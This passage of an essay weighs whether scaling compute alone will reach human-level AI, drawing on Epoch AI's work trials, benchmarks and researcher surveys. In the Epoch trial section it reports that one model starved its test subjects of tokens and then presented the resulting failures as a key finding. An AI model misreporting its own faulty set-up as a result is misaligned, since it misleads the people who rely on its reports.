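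These are a company's claims about its own product, and beating other AI systems is a lower standard than learning as fast as a person. They still count against the view that models trained mainly on text can't handle physical tasks at all.

### Reliability

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus argued that larger networks would keep making errors that no careful person makes, because they match patterns without reasoning from explicit rules. The title's claim looked wrong after GPT-4 came out a year later, but his criticism about errors has held up better.

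OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, a model that was right 91 per cent of the time would get that result (0.91^5 is about 0.62). An accountant with that error rate would need someone to check everything. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3 per cent of a set of 91 long office tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable output, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that had to be pieced together from several sources, mistakes that are harder for a customer to notice.

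METR's time horizons have grown very quickly, but the headline numbers are the task lengths at which models succeed 50 per cent of the time. This growth is compatible with Marcus's view, because a model can get better at tasks of every length and still fail too often to be used unsupervised. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours, the level Claude Mythos Preview reached, unreliable with its current tasks.

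Models can also make mistakes because they misunderstand the request. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wants.

### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. It can read notes and long conversations, but a year of work for one employer doesn't change the model itself. Sutton told the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that he considers language models a dead end because they learn from what people have written and not from the consequences of their own actions.

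Two months later Sutskever said on the same podcast that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models, and said they generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. Sutskever's laboratory has far less compute than OpenAI, so he too has an interest in his conclusion.

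Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models learn from experience. A model plays the complicated board game Earthborne Rangers ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and its score is the better of the last two. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported little evidence that models learned from their mistakes.

Progress from one model to the next has been much faster. In six months, according to Epoch AI, the best models went from struggling to beat the card game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at base difficulty. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17 per cent of runs, while top players win about 85 per cent. In the sequel, which came out in 2026 and is less familiar to models, it won 35 per cent at the hardest setting, compared with about 95 per cent for top players. The gains over those six months came from training new models, which is how developers now make up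 for a model's inability to learn on the job.

Amodei has given the best answer to this criticism. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models may not need to learn on the job, because broad training covers much of what a worker needs to know and a model can read a million tokens of background, or about 50 hours of human reading, before it starts. His argument is plausible for jobs where the necessary knowledge is written down, but weaker for jobs where workers learn from colleagues' reactions or by trying things out.

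### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

The most direct way to test for human-level ability is to have models do actual jobs. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

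In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch applies to its staff. A model would have to meet all of them to take over a task. Every task in the trial would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer, then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

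Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard. A high rank on the index is therefore weak evidence that a model can replace a worker.

The trial covers only a few tasks at one small research institute, and a single unaided attempt is a harsh standard, since people usually get feedback on a draft. Models have nevertheless begun to meet it. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and now partly automates that step. Anson Ho allowed two rounds of comments when he ran a similar test on his own job in February. He put the chance that AI could write a publishable article from supplied data at 5 per cent by the end of 2026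 and 50 per cent by about late 2028 or early 2029, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*.

Some users are more impressed. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business school professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and says that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this excludes most jobs, in which computer work is one task among many. His verdict is therefore compatible with Epoch's.

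### What do AI researchers think?

Most researchers surveyed have rejected the idea that scaling up present methods will be enough. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 language-processing researchers whether existing techniques, given all the compute and data that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17 per cent agreed, though respondents had guessed that 47 per cent would.

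In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

These surveys are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. "Current approaches" could mean pretraining alone or everything the labs do, so a respondent who thought scale and engineering would be enough might have answered either way. Both surveys also predate the large gains on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. A new survey with separate questions about compute and engineering would be more useful.

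### Why the results cannot isolate compute

To test the effect of scale alone fairly, researchers would train several models with the same method and data but different amounts of compute, then measure the disputed ability in each. They have done this for general benchmark scores, using families of open models, but no laboratory appears to have published such a test of reliability or learning on the job in frontier models. Developers instead change method, data and compute at once, and OpenAI names three separate lines of work behind Astra.

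The ARC results show that scores can rise substantially without more training compute. The same Astra model gained about 37 points from a different harness, and the ARC-AGI-2 competition score rose by 67 points in a year among programs that can run offline. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical version of Epoch's index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Total training compute can't explain why a model leads in one field and trails in another, so data and training choices must matter as well.

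Methods and compute multiply each other's effects, so gains from better methods don't show that compute was unimportant. Reinforcement learning produced strong reasoning only once developers had large pretrained models to apply it to. The result therefore can't be neatly divided into separate shares for methods and compute.

Both sides therefore cite the reasoning models as support for their view. Supporters of scaling reply that reinforcement learning and long reasoning are forms of learning and search, the two methods Sutton recommended. They add that critics keep declaring abilities out of reach shortly before models acquire them. Marcus replies that the newer systems succeed by running code and other symbolic tools, which is the hybrid design he had long proposed. The critics' strongest answer comes from Sutskever, who accepts that scaling will keep bringing improvements but expects something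 important to remain missing. His description fits well with a model that beats people at unfamiliar games but mistakes its own faulty set-up for a discovery.

The dispute depends partly on whether training models to reason was a new idea or steady engineering. If it was engineering, laboratories may well produce the next such step on schedule. Even if it was a new idea, it arrived within five years of GPT-3, while compute was growing quickly. Sutskever himself expects a system that learns as people do to arrive in 5 to 20 years, which overlaps with many compute-based forecasts.
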